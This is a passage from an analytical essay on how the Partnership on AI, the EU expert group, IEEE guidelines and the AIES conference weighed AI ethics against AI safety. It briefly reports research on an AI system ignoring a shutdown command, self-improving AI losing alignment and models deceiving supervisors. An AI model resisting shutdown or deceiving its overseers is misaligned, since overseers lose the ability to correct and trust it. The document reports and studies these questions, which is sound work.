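The departure reflected a disagreement about method. Access Now supported human rights impact assessments and red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be banned outright rather than managed as a risk. It rejected "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". (A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision before the full rules apply.) It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Partnership, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and the Partnership had published an explainer on the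 technology without saying whether anyone should use it.

Access Now also pointed out that more governments were becoming open to bans, and said it wanted to work where it would have the most effect. Campaigners could achieve more with their time in city councils than in working groups. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, praised Access Now on Twitter for "recognizing the power in resigning".

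Other rights groups chose to join the Partnership on AI. In the partnership's *PAI Welcomes New Global Partners*, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil said one reason for joining was the question of how to reconcile a rights-based approach with a risk-based one, which Access Now had treated as settled.

Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time, and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She said its work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the problem internally, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be in the best position to take a stance. Lyons left a few months later, and Rebecca Finlay, the acting director, has led the organization since. Finlay's letter introducing the *Partnership on AI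 2020 Annual Report* (2021) listed "consensus-building" among the year's successes.

The resignation is direct evidence of a split between companies and rights groups, but only indirect evidence of one between the ethics and safety research communities, although people often cite it as an episode in that quarrel. Neither the letter nor Lyons's published reply mentions AI safety or existential risk. The ethics side did lose an advocate, and anyone who rejects risk management in favor of bans will also reject some of the policies that safety researchers propose. But nobody in the dispute suggested that Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute had taken Access Now's place.

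### How consensus removes the strongest positions

An earlier dispute concerned S.B. 10, a law California passed in 2018 that would replace cash bail with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is likely to miss court or commit a crime. The Partnership's staff asked academic members to help write a statement about it. Rodrigo Ochigame and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member, objected. Their research had led them to oppose any use of these tools, and they thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical fault that better data could fix.

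Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) quotes emails from a group at the MIT Media Lab. One colleague argued that the Partnership gained companies legitimacy through its association with the ACLU and MIT but gave nonprofits no power. The group urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to quit the Partnership and help form a rival alliance. Ito stayed, but complained privately to a financier that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's objections. The account comes from one side of the argument, and the claim about power is too strong, since the ACLU had a seat on the board. Still, Ito wrote his complaint at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

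The Partnership on AI drew on 30 to 40 partner organizations for its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, and the final text was tougher than the critics expected. It sets out ten requirements that courts should meet before using the tools further, and describes them as largely unfulfilled. An overwhelming majority of the experts agreed that no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Most also thought the tools should be compared with other reforms to the justice system, not just with judges' existing decisions.

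The staff recorded that members had no consensus on the question that mattered most to the Media Lab group, which was whether better tools could ever make it just to detain someone without a hearing. The document has one sentence on the view that the problem was structural, and its recommendations are conditions for responsible use. It also carries a notice that it does not represent the views of any specific member. An organization that wanted a ban could put its name to the project even though the recommendations left out its main position.

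We would expect this result when a group that disagrees looks for common ground. Ochigame distinguishes voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and restrictive laws that limit or ban a technology. Companies usually accept voluntary principles and moderate laws. Rights groups often want restrictions, but many will accept technical adjustments as an improvement. So a joint document tends to recommend adjustments. If a rights group will accept only a ban, there is no common ground, and the forum publishes something neutral or says nothing.

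Commercial interest seems to have limited what the Partnership's members could agree on. Ochigame noted that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so they gave up little by conceding on them. In 2020 the Partnership went further and published a paper arguing that prisons should not use PATTERN, a tool that US authorities were using to choose prisoners for early release. The same year it took no position on facial recognition, a market in which its founders competed. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and AI researchers may simply have agreed more about risk scores than about facial recognition. But the Partnership had no rule requiring unanimity, and the paper on PATTERN shows that it could oppose a technology outright.

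Consensus probably removes the safety community's strongest positions as well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a partner since 2017, published its open letter calling for a pause in training. That October the Partnership published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework to help companies that build large general-purpose models release them safely. A pause would have stopped four partners, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, from doing what the guidance was meant to improve. There is no sign that the institute asked the Partnership to support its pause, and it may have expected such a request to fail. In both cases members could agree on responsible deployment, and those who thought that nobody should deploy the system had to say so elsewhere.

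### Influence that outsiders cannot see

Lyons's defense could be right. A company is more likely to discuss its failures in a private meeting than in front of reporters, and it seldom announces that a critic changed its mind. The Partnership also rarely discloses which members contributed to a policy paper. Outsiders therefore could not tell if it had persuaded a company to drop a harmful product before launch, so the defense needs evidence they can check.

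Some evidence of the Partnership's influence has appeared since Access Now left. The Partnership's own timeline records that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on the treatment of data workers, the people who label and check training data, in 2022. Meta cited the Partnership's advice on publishing risky research when it released the language model OPT-175B that year. The timeline also traces the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops ways to record where an image or video came from, to conversations between members in 2019. By 2025, 18 supporters of the Partnership's framework on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, had submitted case studies on applying it.

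DeepMind's decision is the best of these examples because it concerned a company's own conduct and could cost money. It also came two years after Lyons asked for patience. The case studies are the companies' own accounts, and a company can cite a document much more easily than it can follow it. None of the examples involves a company giving up a profitable product.

On facial recognition, the issue Access Now cared about most, the visible change came from outside the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to police sales in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice. The Partnership may have privately made the companies more open to this, but it had no public position for them to follow. It seems to have influenced working practices that companies can adopt without losing a market, but the only evidence of wider influence is Lyons's own account.

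### Who else left

The Chinese search company Baidu left in June 2020, four months before Access Now. It cited the cost of membership, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. Wired contrasted this explanation with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion and pointed to growing tension between the United States and China. Whatever the true reason, it had little to do with ethics or safety.

Comparing the lists of 2017 and 2025 turns up quieter departures:

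- Ten of the twelve companies that joined in 2017 are gone, including Accenture, Nvidia, SAP and Salesforce. Only Intel and Sony remain, along with all of the founders. Larger companies bought some of the missing start-ups.
- Four of the 18 ethics and rights groups are gone: Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, EFF and the British think tank Doteveryone, which closed in 2020.
- One of the three safety groups is gone, the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

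Among the members of 2017, later corporate recruits were much more likely to disappear than critics were, which does not fit a simple story in which companies drove civil society out. But which critics left matters more than how many, because Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and EFF are three of the world's most prominent rights organizations. Amnesty and EFF, like the ACLU, had campaigned for bans on facial recognition. VentureBeat still listed Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and EFF as members in October 2020. A partner list from about 2021 on the Partnership on AI's old website includes EFF but not the other two. That copy also lacks Google and Facebook, which were certainly members, so the date of each exit is uncertain.

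None of the three appears to have published a reason. In 2013 EFF left a similar body, the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and rights organizations, because it could no longer sign joint statements with companies that were barred from speaking freely about government surveillance. EFF may have left the Partnership on similar grounds, but that is a guess. The ACLU and Article 19 stayed, which shows that an organization can campaign publicly for bans and remain a member.

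No safety group is known to have resigned in protest. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI have been partners since 2017, and in October 2025 the Partnership on AI welcomed the Korea AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI, a safety organization with offices in Beijing and Singapore. These groups may be satisfied with the Partnership, or they may expect little from it, since safety researchers have many other ways to reach the companies, and find membership little burden.

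### Where the agenda went after 2020

In the year after the resignation, the Partnership still worked more on ethics than on safety. Of the four main resources it published in 2021, one was about fairer algorithmic decisions, one about data workers and one about documenting how developers build a system. The fourth, on when researchers should hold back risky findings, was closer to safety.

The mixture changed in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The Partnership published its foundation-model guidance, its synthetic media framework, and guidelines on sharing AI's economic gains. It held its first policy forum and took part in the discussions around the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Its tax return for 2024 lists five focus areas: labor, media integrity, fairness and accountability, documentation, and safety-critical AI.

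Since then, the Partnership on AI's agenda has drifted toward safety, judging by how it labels its work. Its website's menu still included the fairness program in 2025, next to "Safety-Critical AI". In early 2026 the Partnership listed "AI Safety" and "Enterprise" but no fairness program, and by the middle of the year it had also removed "Inclusive Research & Design".

The Partnership's publications show a smaller change. In 2025 it issued guidance on involving affected communities in AI design and on collecting demographic data to detect discrimination, as well as a report on workers. It still promoted the guidance on affected communities on its homepage in August 2026. What it calls safety is only part of what the safety community studies, and it has no programs on technical alignment or existential risk. Its main 2025 product in this area is a framework for deciding when companies should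 monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for failures as they happen, a subject that interests both the ethics and safety communities.

The clearer growth is in work for companies that use AI without building it. A steering committee on enterprise AI includes Salesforce, which is no longer on the partner list. In February 2026 the Partnership on AI announced a forum on enterprise AI governance with the bank JPMorganChase, and one of its new vice-chairs comes from Capital One. The plan for 2027 to 2031 centers on "trust in the AI value chain", with special attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Ethics researchers would probably recognize more of their concerns in that plan than safety researchers would, though neither community would have worded it this way.

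## The European Commission's expert group and the IEEE guidelines

Most mixed forums publish only the final version of what their members write. Two also published drafts: the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020, and the engineering association IEEE, whose volunteers wrote a long guide called *Ethically Aligned Design*. Their successive versions show what a mixed membership kept and gave up. Several members of the Commission's group also described the arguments behind the changes.

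### Who sat on the Commission's group

In June 2018 the Commission picked 52 members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. It wanted two documents from them, one with ethics guidelines and one with recommendations on policy and investment.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), who represented Europe's universities in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. His figure for civil society was generous. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) lists the final membership as 23 from industry, 17 from academia, four from public authorities and six from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted trade associations as industry, which raised the industry total to 26, half of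 the original group.

Fanny Hidvegi represented Access Now, Ursula Pachl represented European consumer organizations, and Thiébault Weber represented the European Trade Union Confederation, which got a seat only because one of its member unions gave up a place. The member best known for work on existential risk was Jaan Tallinn, who had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's first conference.

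EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) describes internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil-society experts and fewer companies. Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, defended the outcome by saying that the group had to cover research, business and law as well as ethics, and that the Commission wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors. These reasons explain the large number of company seats, but they don't explain why civil society ended up with so few.

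### How red lines became "critical concerns"

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines for AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta report that the two held several workshops and settled on a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. A leaked early draft contained such a list. The applications on it "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*.

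The High-Level Expert Group's official draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), came out on December 18 without red lines. The same subjects now appeared under the heading "critical concerns", and the wording had become conditional. Large-scale scoring by public authorities endangered people's freedom "especially when" the authorities used it disproportionately or without a legitimate, stated purpose. On autonomous weapons, the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position, but added that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. The members admitted that they had not agreed on how worrying any of these uses were, and asked the public for its views.

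The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that the draft received more than 500 comments. The final text of April 2019 did not restore the red lines and still treated the four subjects as concerns, so the decisive change had come before the public saw any official draft.

Metzinger told EUobserver that after several meetings the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared.

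Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) quotes her as saying that the group's work was balanced and did not favor industry. The article also quotes Microsoft's comment on the December draft, which praised the group for writing of "concerns" rather than "red lines". Microsoft had no seat of its own but belonged to DigitalEurope. The only evidence for the ultimatum is Metzinger's account. There is much stronger evidence that industry wanted the term removed, since Pachl supports him on this and Microsoft publicly said it liked the result.

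In Hirschman's terms, the ultimatum used the threat of exit as a form of voice. The threat was strong because the guidelines were voluntary and the group planned a procedure for companies and others to formally endorse them. If the companies had walked out, few of them would have signed. The rights groups could threaten only to withdraw the credibility they lent the group, as at the Partnership on AI.

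Companies found it harder to add text than to keep it out. When Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying a passage from Google's ethics guidelines, other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that the guidelines were fine but Google's practice did not match them.

### The passage on long-term risks

The December draft had a fifth critical concern, "potential longer-term concerns", which its authors described as highly controversial among themselves. It gave three examples:

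- artificial consciousness, which could create large amounts of suffering and oblige people to give some AI systems rights
- artificial moral agents, systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them, which could make it hard to hold any human responsible
- artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision, which might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

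The draft called these possibilities speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but said the harm could be very high in some cases. It therefore recommended spending resources to reduce the uncertainty about them. This is close to the safety community's standard argument, and it appeared in an official EU consultation four years before ChatGPT.

A short paragraph from the section survived in the final version, although Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely". The paragraph advises regular assessment of long-term concerns because their impact could be high, but it omits the explanations of how things might go wrong and the call to invest in studying these concerns. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic.

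The pressure this time reportedly came from ethicists. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. If that is right, two prominent AI ethics scholars opposed the safety community's main subject with the same threat that companies had used against red lines. But the article quotes neither of them on this, and the claim has less support than the one about industry.

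Funding ties do not show that companies were behind this cut as well. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil-society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory, but he said he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom. Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair while on the group, also denied any influence. Access Now took money from technology companies too and still pushed for red lines, so funding was a poor guide to what a member would say. The episode also does not fit Bristow and colleagues' argument that talk of existential risk serves technology companies, because industry had half of the group's seats and nobody is reported to have fought to keep such talk in.

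Metzinger lost on both points. His slides for a meeting at the European Parliament in March 2019 list the missing red lines as bad news, and artificial general intelligence and artificial consciousness as unsolved issues. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, had helped him with some late text, but none of it survived. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

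### Did the guidelines delay regulation?

Metzinger called the result ethics washing, which he defined as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He also objected to the group's central idea of "trustworthy AI". In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI would behave badly more effectively. Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject and did not want Europe to discard them. He wanted universities to take over the debate, with one-eighth of the planned investment going to a European ethics center and a network for teaching and public education.

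There is some evidence of delay. In November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of laws because it feared the guidelines would be late. More than a year later the Commission published a white paper on AI regulation that disappointed many of the group's members, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

Other evidence counts against the charge, at least as a description of the whole project. The December draft stated that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. In June 2019 the group delivered its second document, which the European Commission describes as 33 recommendations, including a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. That ban was one of the red lines that members had removed from the guidelines a few months earlier. Pachl, who helped lead the work on regulation, still thought that part of the document "rather watered-down".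 In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law, which the EU adopted in 2024. Some companies may well have hoped that ethics would replace regulation. If so, the guidelines delayed regulation by two years at most, and perhaps not at all, because the Commission might not have moved faster without them.

The table compares the five concerns in the guidelines with the law.

| Subject | Guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
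|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Critical concern | Ban on social scoring |
| Identification by face or other bodily features | Critical concern | Ban on some uses, with exceptions for the police |
| AI systems that pass as human | Critical concern | Duty to inform people |
| Autonomous weapons | Critical concern | No rules, because the Act excludes military uses |
| Advanced general AI | A short paragraph and a footnote | Extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |

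Two of the red lines became law in some form. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) discusses the bans in the Act's Article 5. Metzinger had written in 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines, and that Commission proposed the first bans. It is hard to say how much credit the expert group deserves, because rights groups campaigned for bans and the European Parliament pressed to widen them.

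The guidelines' influence is easier to see in the Act's general requirements. The guidelines had set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. EUobserver found that the 2021 proposal used five of them. The Commission explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being was too vague for a legal act. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) points out that the final Act explicitly refers to the guidelines in its preamble.

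Long-term risk returned through rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which continued after ChatGPT came out, and the preamble now mentions the risk of losing control over a model that is not aligned with human intent. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, the largest developers are to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and release a model only if its risk stays below that level.

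Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the guidelines treated ethics as a matter for public debate, whereas the code turns it into technical documentation and leaves out labor and the environment. Their evidence suggests that the EU's texts moved toward safety after the expert group ended. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the code deals with one class of models, and the Act's rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing cover much of what the ethics community studies.

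### What the IEEE dropped

The IEEE's guide had more room for disagreement than the Commission's because separate committees wrote its chapters. The IEEE published the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* for comment in December 2017 and called the finished text of March 2019 the first edition. The Commission's group took the ethical principles in its December 2018 draft from a survey of existing lists, including the IEEE's second version, the Asilomar AI Principles and the tenets of the Partnership on AI.

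The second version had 13 chapters. One covered the safety and beneficence of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It warned that such systems could affect the world on a scale not seen since the Industrial Revolution, and that they might be much harder to make safe than today's systems. Another covered autonomous weapons and recommended that people keep meaningful control over them.

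| | Second version, 2017 | First edition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | 5 | 8, with data agency, effectiveness and competence added |
| Personal data, law, policy, well-being | A chapter each | A chapter each |
| General intelligence and superintelligence | A chapter | No chapter |
| Autonomous weapons | A chapter | No chapter |
| Mixed reality, which blends virtual and physical surroundings | A chapter | No chapter |

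The two tables of contents show that the IEEE dropped the chapter on superintelligence, but not why. The editors may have found the subject too speculative for a guide that was now supposed to take engineers "from principles to practice", or the committee may not have had a text ready. A quarrel between the ethics and safety communities doesn't easily explain all three missing chapters, because one of them covered mixed reality, which the two communities never argued about.

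In both bodies the ethics community kept most of the document, including privacy, accountability and human rights, while the safety community lost nearly all of the one chapter or subsection it had started with. Ethics therefore gained share of the text, but its campaigners did not get what they wanted most. The Commission's group gave up the red lines before it shortened the passage on long-term risks, and the IEEE dropped its chapter on weapons at the same time as the one on superintelligence. Both communities' strongest proposals failed, and in the Commission's group different people seem to have defeated them, with companies opposing the bans and ethicists opposing the warnings about superintelligence.

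## The AI, Ethics, and Society conference from 2018 to 2026

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) in 2018 and have held it every year since. Unlike an expert group, whose members have to share one document, a conference can accept papers that contradict each other, so nobody at AIES had to give up a red line or a warning about superintelligence. Its programs list the accepted papers by title, so outsiders can count how much of each community's work it attracted.

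### New Orleans, February 2018

The first meeting took place alongside AAAI's much larger annual conference. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors, two of them from the safety community: the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to civilization. The others were IBM, the accounting firm PwC, Tulane University, and DeepMind Ethics & Society, the laboratory's ethics research group.

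The conference opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Despite the safety-related topic, none of the four panelists specialized in alignment. They were Wallach, the economist Jason Furman, the AI researcher Peter Stone, and the philosopher Paula Boddington. The Future of Life Institute had funded Boddington's work on codes of ethics for AI. The organizers' description mentioned bias, regulation and lost jobs as well as value alignment.

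The program committee, whose 44 members reviewed the papers, included both safety and ethics researchers. The safety researchers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers on alignment; Victoria Krakovna, who worked on safety at DeepMind and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The ethics researchers included Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Dignum, who joined the European Commission's expert group later that year. The four program chairs included Rossi and Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped to found the Cambridge center.

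On the first morning of talks, a session on value alignment came just before one on bias and fairness. In the alignment session, Ryan Carey presented a paper on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Carey examined a design in which the system is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behavior. Such a system should obey a shutdown command because the command is evidence of what they want. Carey described cases in which a programmer's mistake removes this reason to obey, and the system ignores the command. The session's other three papers were about moral norms, ethical preferences and robots that move politely through crowds.

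The format made it hard for the ethics and safety communities to avoid each other. Sessions ran one at a time in one room, each with four 10-minute talks followed by a 20-minute discussion among the speakers. Anyone who stayed for the morning heard talks on both shutdown commands and biased text classifiers.

A safety paper also won the best-paper award. *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is about the danger of describing AI development as a race. But the five invited talks were about jobs, civil liberties, empathy, moral dilemmas for driverless cars, and judgment calls in ordinary driving, and none was about catastrophic risk. From the start, safety was more prominent among the sponsors and reviewers than in the program.

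### Madrid, October 2025

In 2025, ethics researchers gave both keynotes. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2025), Miriam Fernandez spoke about technology that enables violence against women, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who had led the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, spoke about the future of the field. One panel compared approaches to governing AI and the other discussed how to teach AI ethics. The host, IE University (2025), presented the conference as the main event of its "AI Ethics Week".

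Ruttkamp-Bloem warned in her keynote abstract that AI ethics could disappear from debates about responsible AI. In her account, the field produced abstract principles until about 2020, found that they had little effect, and then turned to technical methods. She argued that this turn helped to shift discussion of responsible AI "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk". She may well have been right that safety was displacing ethics in government and industry, but the conference had hardly any safety on its main stage. Her talk shows that members of a community can feel outnumbered at a forum where they form the majority.

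Eleven sessions of talks covered subjects such as power in the AI industry, bias, datasets, chatbot companions and hiring. Two sessions had topics close to AI safety. "Alignment with Whom?" included a paper on the problems of combining many people's values into one system, and "Risk Management" included one on guardrails, the filters that stop a model from producing harmful output.

The papers that safety researchers would most easily recognize as belonging to their field were posters. One tested whether AI agents drift from their assigned goal during a long task. Another proposed a way to investigate incidents involving agents, and a third addressed what counts as a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

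### Malmö, October 2026

The 2026 meeting had a similar main program. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists keynotes on human rights, AI in Nordic public services, the limits of responsible AI, and the lessons of computer security research. The last was the closest to safety, since security researchers also plan for adversaries and unexpected failures. Dignum, a conference co-chair, moderated a panel on the geopolitics of AI governance. None of the ten sessions had alignment or safety in its title, though one discussion was about "trust, dependence, and human oversight".

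Some well-known safety researchers still co-wrote papers for the conference. In the proceedings from AAAI (2026), David Krueger has a paper on the limits of governing AI through evaluations, and Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan have one on AI agents that flood government services with requests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2016 paper that introduced the design Carey had criticized in New Orleans, has one on fitting an AI system to the person its user would like to be.

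### How many papers were about safety?

The table sorts papers by title and leaves out student abstracts. "Core safety" covers titles about AI agents that go wrong or escape control, attacks on models and defenses against them, accidents, AI races, large-scale risk, mechanistic interpretability, or AI safety as a field. "Alignment" covers titles about fitting AI systems to human values. "Machine morality" covers titles about systems that make moral judgments or follow social norms. "Bias and fairness" includes stereotypes, discrimination and equity. Each paper counts once, in the first group that fits. The 2026 column covers only a sample, the first 21 titles in each of the four proceedings volumes, which list papers alphabetically by author.

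| Subject | 2018 (60 papers) | 2025 (238 papers) | 2026 (sample of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety | 3 (5%) | 10 (4%) | 5 (6%) |
| Alignment | 2 (3%) | 8 (3%) | 5 (6%) |
| Machine morality | 12 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Bias and fairness | 11 (18%) | 45 (19%) | 8 (10%) |
| Other subjects | 32 (53%) | 170 (71%) | 64 (76%) |

The share of safety papers hardly changed. Core safety and alignment together made up 8 percent of the papers in both 2018 and 2025. The share was 12 percent in 2026, but with a sample of only 84 papers, the rise could easily be due to chance.

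Titles are only a rough guide to a paper's subject, and another reader would classify some papers differently. Several borderline titles are about sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), AI strategy, or the risks of agents at work. Counting all borderline papers as safety papers would raise the safety share to 12 percent in 2018, 10 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in 2026. The 2018 figure is also uncertain because it is based on so few papers. Neither version of the count shows ethics papers displacing safety papers.

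In most of the 2025 alignment papers, "alignment" concerned whose values a system should follow, for example how to represent several cultures or the public's views. AAAI's second volume for 2026 includes an alignment paper titled *AI Alignment Without Representation*. Whose values to follow is an ethics question about a safety subject, and work on it resembles the critical bridging that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found to be rare. They counted such papers as ethics in their own comparison.

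Machine morality was the subject that shrank substantially, from a fifth of the papers to about a fiftieth. In 2018 researchers presented work on robots that learn norms, programs that resolve conflicts between rules, and provably moral agents. This work could interest both communities, because a machine that follows human norms helps prevent both discrimination and disaster. The subject probably declined partly because chatbots gave researchers so much existing behavior to study. Researchers in 2025 studied, for instance, how language models respond to people with disabilities, and fewer tried to design a moral machine from scratch.

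Safety papers were at least as likely as papers overall to get a talk rather than a poster. In 2018, four of the five safety papers got talks, compared with 32 of all 60 papers. In 2025, four of 18 did (22 percent), compared with 44 of 238 overall (18 percent). The chairs wrote that posters were no less prestigious and that they assigned papers to make each session coherent. Still, the change in scale weakened the 2018 format. Someone who attended every talk heard about half of the papers in New Orleans in 2018, but fewer than one in five in Madrid in 2025, and could skip the posters.

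### From 61 papers to 238

The 2025 program chairs published these figures, from which the acceptance rates follow.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Program committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
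| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

The number of papers at the first meeting, in 2018, is slightly uncertain. The chairs gave it as 57 in the text beside their table, but the program lists 60. Withdrawals may explain the difference, which is too small to affect any comparison here.

AIES barely grew between 2019 and 2023. Submissions then tripled in two years, after ChatGPT had made AI part of many people's work and study. The organizers kept accepting about a third of them. The conference chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far, although the 2023 committee had accepted a smaller share.

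The 2023 meeting was about the same size as the 2019 one, so the sheer number of ethics papers cannot have crowded out safety papers before 2024. If safety researchers lost interest before then, they had some other reason.

### What the calls for papers invited

The 2018 call for papers for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) suggested twelve topics. Three belonged mainly to safety: value alignment, human-level AI and controlling AI. The call also listed value alignment first among public concerns, before bias, regulation and lost jobs.

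The 2026 call, AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, has thirty entries under five headings, with one entry repeated. About four concern safety:

- governance, regulation, control, safety and security of AI
- value alignment and moral decision making
- control, alignment and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or plentiful for people to check directly
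- ethics and safety in agents and robots.

Safety fell from 25 percent of the topics in 2018 to about 13 percent in 2026. But the number of safety topics rose slightly, and they included "scalable oversight," a term from current alignment research. The organizers evidently still wanted safety papers. "Human-level AI" disappeared from the topics, although laboratories had come much closer to building it.

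Elsewhere in the call, though, the chairs "especially" encouraged work on real deployments and institutions, comparisons between countries, and reflection on ethics in practice. The new headings included political economy, global inequality and critique. A researcher who studies how a future model might deceive its supervisors could submit a paper, but little in the call described that work. AAAI's registration page made the emphasis plainer, summarizing the conference's focus as trustworthiness, fairness, privacy, governance, human-AI interaction and social impact.

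A topic list shows what organizers will consider, but authors decide where to send their work. From the conference's first year, 2018, through 2025, safety's share of the papers was a third or less of its share of the 2018 topics.

### Did sponsors change the conference?

No safety nonprofit appears among the known recent sponsors. An encyclopedia entry, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists Google, Lenovo, IBM and the US National Science Foundation for 2025, and Sony, eBay, Salesforce, DeepMind and Meta for earlier years. TU Dortmund's *We are at the AAAI/ACM AIES 2025 in Madrid!* (2025) also mentions Google, IBM and Lenovo. For 2026, *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) lists Google as a gold sponsor and IBM as a silver sponsor. Of the sponsors of the 2018 conference in New Orleans, only IBM appears on that page, though Google owns DeepMind, another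 2018 sponsor.

| | 2018 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits among the sponsors | 2 | None | None |
| Technology companies | IBM, DeepMind | Google, IBM, Lenovo | Google, IBM |
| Core safety and alignment papers | 8% | 8% | 12% (sample) |

The share of safety papers at AIES did not fall when the conference went without the safety donors' money, as it should have if that money had brought the papers there. The money may have mattered in other ways. For example, the donors could have encouraged the organizers to choose superhuman intelligence for the opening panel, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

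The 2018 sponsors paid for invited speakers and social events, subsidized fees, and helped students attend. The organizers picked 20 of 65 student applicants to receive free registration and a travel grant. Only one of the 20 student posters had AI risk in its title, while others were about privacy, bias, elections and overtrust in robots. The Future of Life Institute, which chose the attendees at its own conferences, helped pay for this meeting but did not choose who came.

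Companies had some opportunity to push the conference toward ethics, because losing a sponsor would hurt it. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* credits sponsors with keeping fees low and funding student scholarships. But the program contains plenty that a technology company would not choose to promote. The first session in Madrid included a paper on freeing AI policy from "capitalist capture" and a guide to resistance for technology workers. In Malmö, where Google was the top sponsor, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter gave a keynote that blamed lobbying by large technology companies for weakening European law. In her abstract in AIES's *Keynote Speakers*, she argues that the public is in effect a shareholder in AI companies and deserves socially beneficial technology in return.

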